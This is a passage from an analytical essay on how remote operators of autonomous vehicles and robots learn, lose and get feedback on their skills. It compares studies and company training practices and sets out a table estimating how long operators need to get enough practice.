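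These experiments repeated known tasks. *SPOT* (2026), which tested a new interface for humanoids, comes closer to a rescue because one of its tasks involved an unexpected drop. With the new interface, three people who had used teleoperation or immersive displays before completed that task in about 16 seconds, and seven novices took 21. The experienced people also took 21 seconds with one of the older interfaces, so the new interface made up for the novices' inexperience. But three people are too few to settle much, and recovering from one kind of drop doesn't test whether someone can work out what has gone wrong.

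An easy test may fail to distinguish experts from novices. In *Fine Wrist Control as a Marker of Surgical Teleoperation Expertise* (2026), the two groups differed mainly on the harder trials, where experts moved their wrists less. On the easier trials, experts averaged 4.8 seconds and novices 5.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. A certification test made up of everyday cases could similarly give a newcomer and a veteran similar passing scores, even though only the veteran could manage a difficult case.

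Trainees also start from different levels. *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (2026) notes that earlier experience with games, virtual reality or robots may affect performance considerably. Novices in the study learned to control a home-care robot in stages, using one arm before they used both to hand over a large basket. Vay's trainees varied most in their early kilometres. Companies would therefore do better to end training when a person performs well enough, rather than after a fixed number of days.

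None of these experiments appears to have started timing while the operator was attending to something else, so they don't show how long a worker in Manila, after two quiet hours, needs to notice a fallen can, put on a headset and understand the scene.

### Remote assistance

There appears to be no published learning curve for remote assistance, although it is remote operators' main job at most of the robotaxi companies. Experiments on it have mostly compared interfaces. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) asked people to guide automated vehicles through road works using three methods, with one to four requests waiting at a time. Each participant handled 30 requests after practising until they felt confident. The researchers varied the order of the methods so that practice would not favour any of them. This suited a comparison of methods, but it averages out the improvement with practice that a training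 manager would want to see.

Tener and Lanir argue that ready-made commands make the job easier to learn, because an operator who moves from a shuttle to a lorry can use the same commands. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. Their participants spent about 90 minutes clicking through a prototype, and one of them estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten and that the rest would need manual driving. If so, operators would have to learn both skills and would get less practice at manual driving, which is harder.

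Waymo could produce a learning curve from its logs by plotting the error rate for each kind of request against the number of those requests an agent has answered.

Air traffic control gives some idea of how long it can take to learn to judge traffic from a screen. New controllers in the United States usually need two to three years to certify fully, and spend much of that time handling live traffic under supervision. But a controller has to track many aircraft at once and can't stop them while deciding what to do, whereas a remote assistant usually answers one question about a car that can wait. Two years would be far too long to spend learning to identify closed lanes. It seems less excessive for the people who had to decide which cars to free first in the San Francisco blackout, since their work was more like a controller's.

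### How quickly unused skills fade

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they rarely use, and later research supports her. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined many experiments and found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A typical person would do worse than roughly 92% of people who had just finished training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

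In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar difference among airline pilots. They put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some of the automation. The pilots' hand flying was mostly still good, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

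Neither study tested remote operators. If the pattern holds for them, an operator who hasn't handled a police roadblock for months will still know which button to press, but may be worse at recognizing one. Physical control could also fade faster in a remote driver with 20 or 30 hours of practice than in an airline pilot with a career of flying.

Waymo's six-monthly retraining therefore matters most for rare requests. If an agent gets a type of request 2.3 times a year on average, the chance of getting none in six months is exp(−1.15), or about 32%. If the agent gets it 0.23 times a year, the chance is 89%. When such a request arrives, an agent who has practised it only in retraining will have last done so about three months earlier on average, and sometimes nearly six.

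This research gives no particular reason to choose a six-month interval, since how fast people lose a skill depends on the task and on how well they learned it. American air traffic controllers have to work their positions every month to stay current. Waymo could divide the same training time into monthly sessions, which would cut the average time since an agent's last session to about two weeks. It could also test agents at the start of each session to measure how much they had forgotten.

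### Finding out how the case ended

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that experience makes people's judgement reliable only when situations follow regular patterns and people get timely feedback. Lane closures probably follow regular enough patterns, but it is unclear whether remote operators get timely feedback on how they handle routine requests.

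Physical control gives operators a lot of feedback. A remote driver who brakes late sees the car roll over the stop line, and an operator who grips a can badly sees it fall. This may help explain why Vay's trainees improved so much in about 20 hours.

Remote assistance provides much less feedback, because an agent at Waymo usually returns to the pool of available agents within seconds. Even an agent who kept watching might learn the wrong lesson. When the agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No" about the school bus, the car drove on, as it would have after a correct "No". If agents judge their answers by whether the car moves, they will mistake errors like this for correct answers.

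In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts said that after remote driving, the operator should keep watching the vehicle until the connection ends. Remote assistants could do the same, but an extra 20 seconds on each of 60 requests would take 20 minutes of a shift. Keeping the connection open only after unusual requests would be more practical.

The companies mostly rely on later reviews. May Mobility has the most complete system. Its managers watch agents during live shifts, and the company records agents' screens and simulates badly handled sessions so that agents can see the scene again and choose differently. Zoox's supervisors also monitor performance in real time and give immediate feedback where they think it appropriate.

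Tesla's weekly audits should correct a misunderstanding before it becomes a habit, but only if the audited cases include one that reveals it. Waymo coaches agents monthly, so an agent who makes a mistake waits about two weeks on average for the next session. At 60 requests a shift, the agent will have answered about 550 more by then.

Agents may also hear much more about their speed than about their accuracy, because software can time every request but somebody usually has to review an answer to know whether it was right. An agent who hears about slow responses every week and about a few wrong answers once a month will probably learn to answer quickly.

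Reviewers should judge a remote agent's answer as well as its outcome. Nobody was hurt when the car passed the bus in Austin, but the answer was still wrong. Likewise, an agent who refuses to approve a path because the picture is too blurred has made a good decision, even if the path turns out to be clear.

Some feedback could be automatic. For example, if a car needs help again within a minute, the software could send the first agent a short clip to watch at the end of the shift, while they still remember the scene. This method would miss mistakes that caused no further trouble, so random reviews would still be necessary.

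### Practice needed and practice available

How long an operator must stay to get enough practice depends on the skill. The table combines the experiments with the earlier estimates of how many interventions operators handle, assuming 220 shifts a year. Only the 20-hour figure for remote driving comes from a measured learning curve. The 1,000 routine answers and ten rare cases are guesses, and nobody has tested whether rescuing shop robots also takes 20 hours to learn.

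| Skill | Practice needed | Practice available | Time to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests, busy centre | 1,000 answers | 105 a shift | 10 shifts |
| Routine requests, quiet centre | 1,000 answers | 11 a shift | 5 months |
| One kind of rare request, shared among all agents | 10 cases | 2.3 a year | 4.3 years |
| The same, sent only to a senior team | 10 cases | 23 a year | 5 months |
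| Remote driving as a last resort | 20 hours | 2 minutes a shift | 2.7 years |
| Rescuing dropped items with a robot's arm | 20 hours | 16 to 50 minutes a shift | 1 to 4 months |

#### Routine requests

If 1,000 answers are enough practice, turnover does little harm. Almost everyone at the busy centre reaches that number within two weeks. At the quiet centre, about 15% of staff would still be short of it if 40% left each year and headcount stayed level, or 36% if headcount also doubled every year. A company can manage this by keeping new agents under supervision for longer. But if agents need 5,000 answers, those at the quiet centre would take about two years to get enough practice, and turnover would matter a great deal.

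#### Rare judgements

Agents would need 4.3 years to learn these kinds of request from live work alone, and few stay that long. At a centre of constant size with 40% turnover, about 18% of staff have been there at least that long. At one that also doubles every year, fewer than 1% have. Lowering turnover to 20% at the constant-size centre would raise the share to only about 42%. An agent would need 43 years to learn a kind of request ten times rarer.

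A senior team can get enough live practice at the less rare kinds of intervention but has to practice the rarer kinds on recordings. It isn't known how much operators learn from a recorded case compared with a live one. Even if they learned only a tenth as much, they would learn as much from 100 recordings as from 10 live cases, in less than two hours at a minute per recording.

#### Physical control

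Operators of shop robots probably get enough practice at moving the arm within a few months of ordinary work, so most who stay a year should become good at common recoveries. They would learn little more by staying longer unless the robots also failed in new ways.

An operator who drives a car only as a last resort drives too little to learn on the job. At two minutes a shift, 20 hours of practice would take 2.7 years, longer than the average tenure at a centre with 40% turnover. The practice has to come before live work, and 20 hours is less than three full shifts at the controls. Some of it should be in tight spaces at walking pace, because all five of Tesla's reported crashes under remote control happened below 10 mph. Hans and colleagues left car parks out of their data, so even Vay's learning curve may not apply to the kind of driving that Tesla's operators have found hardest.
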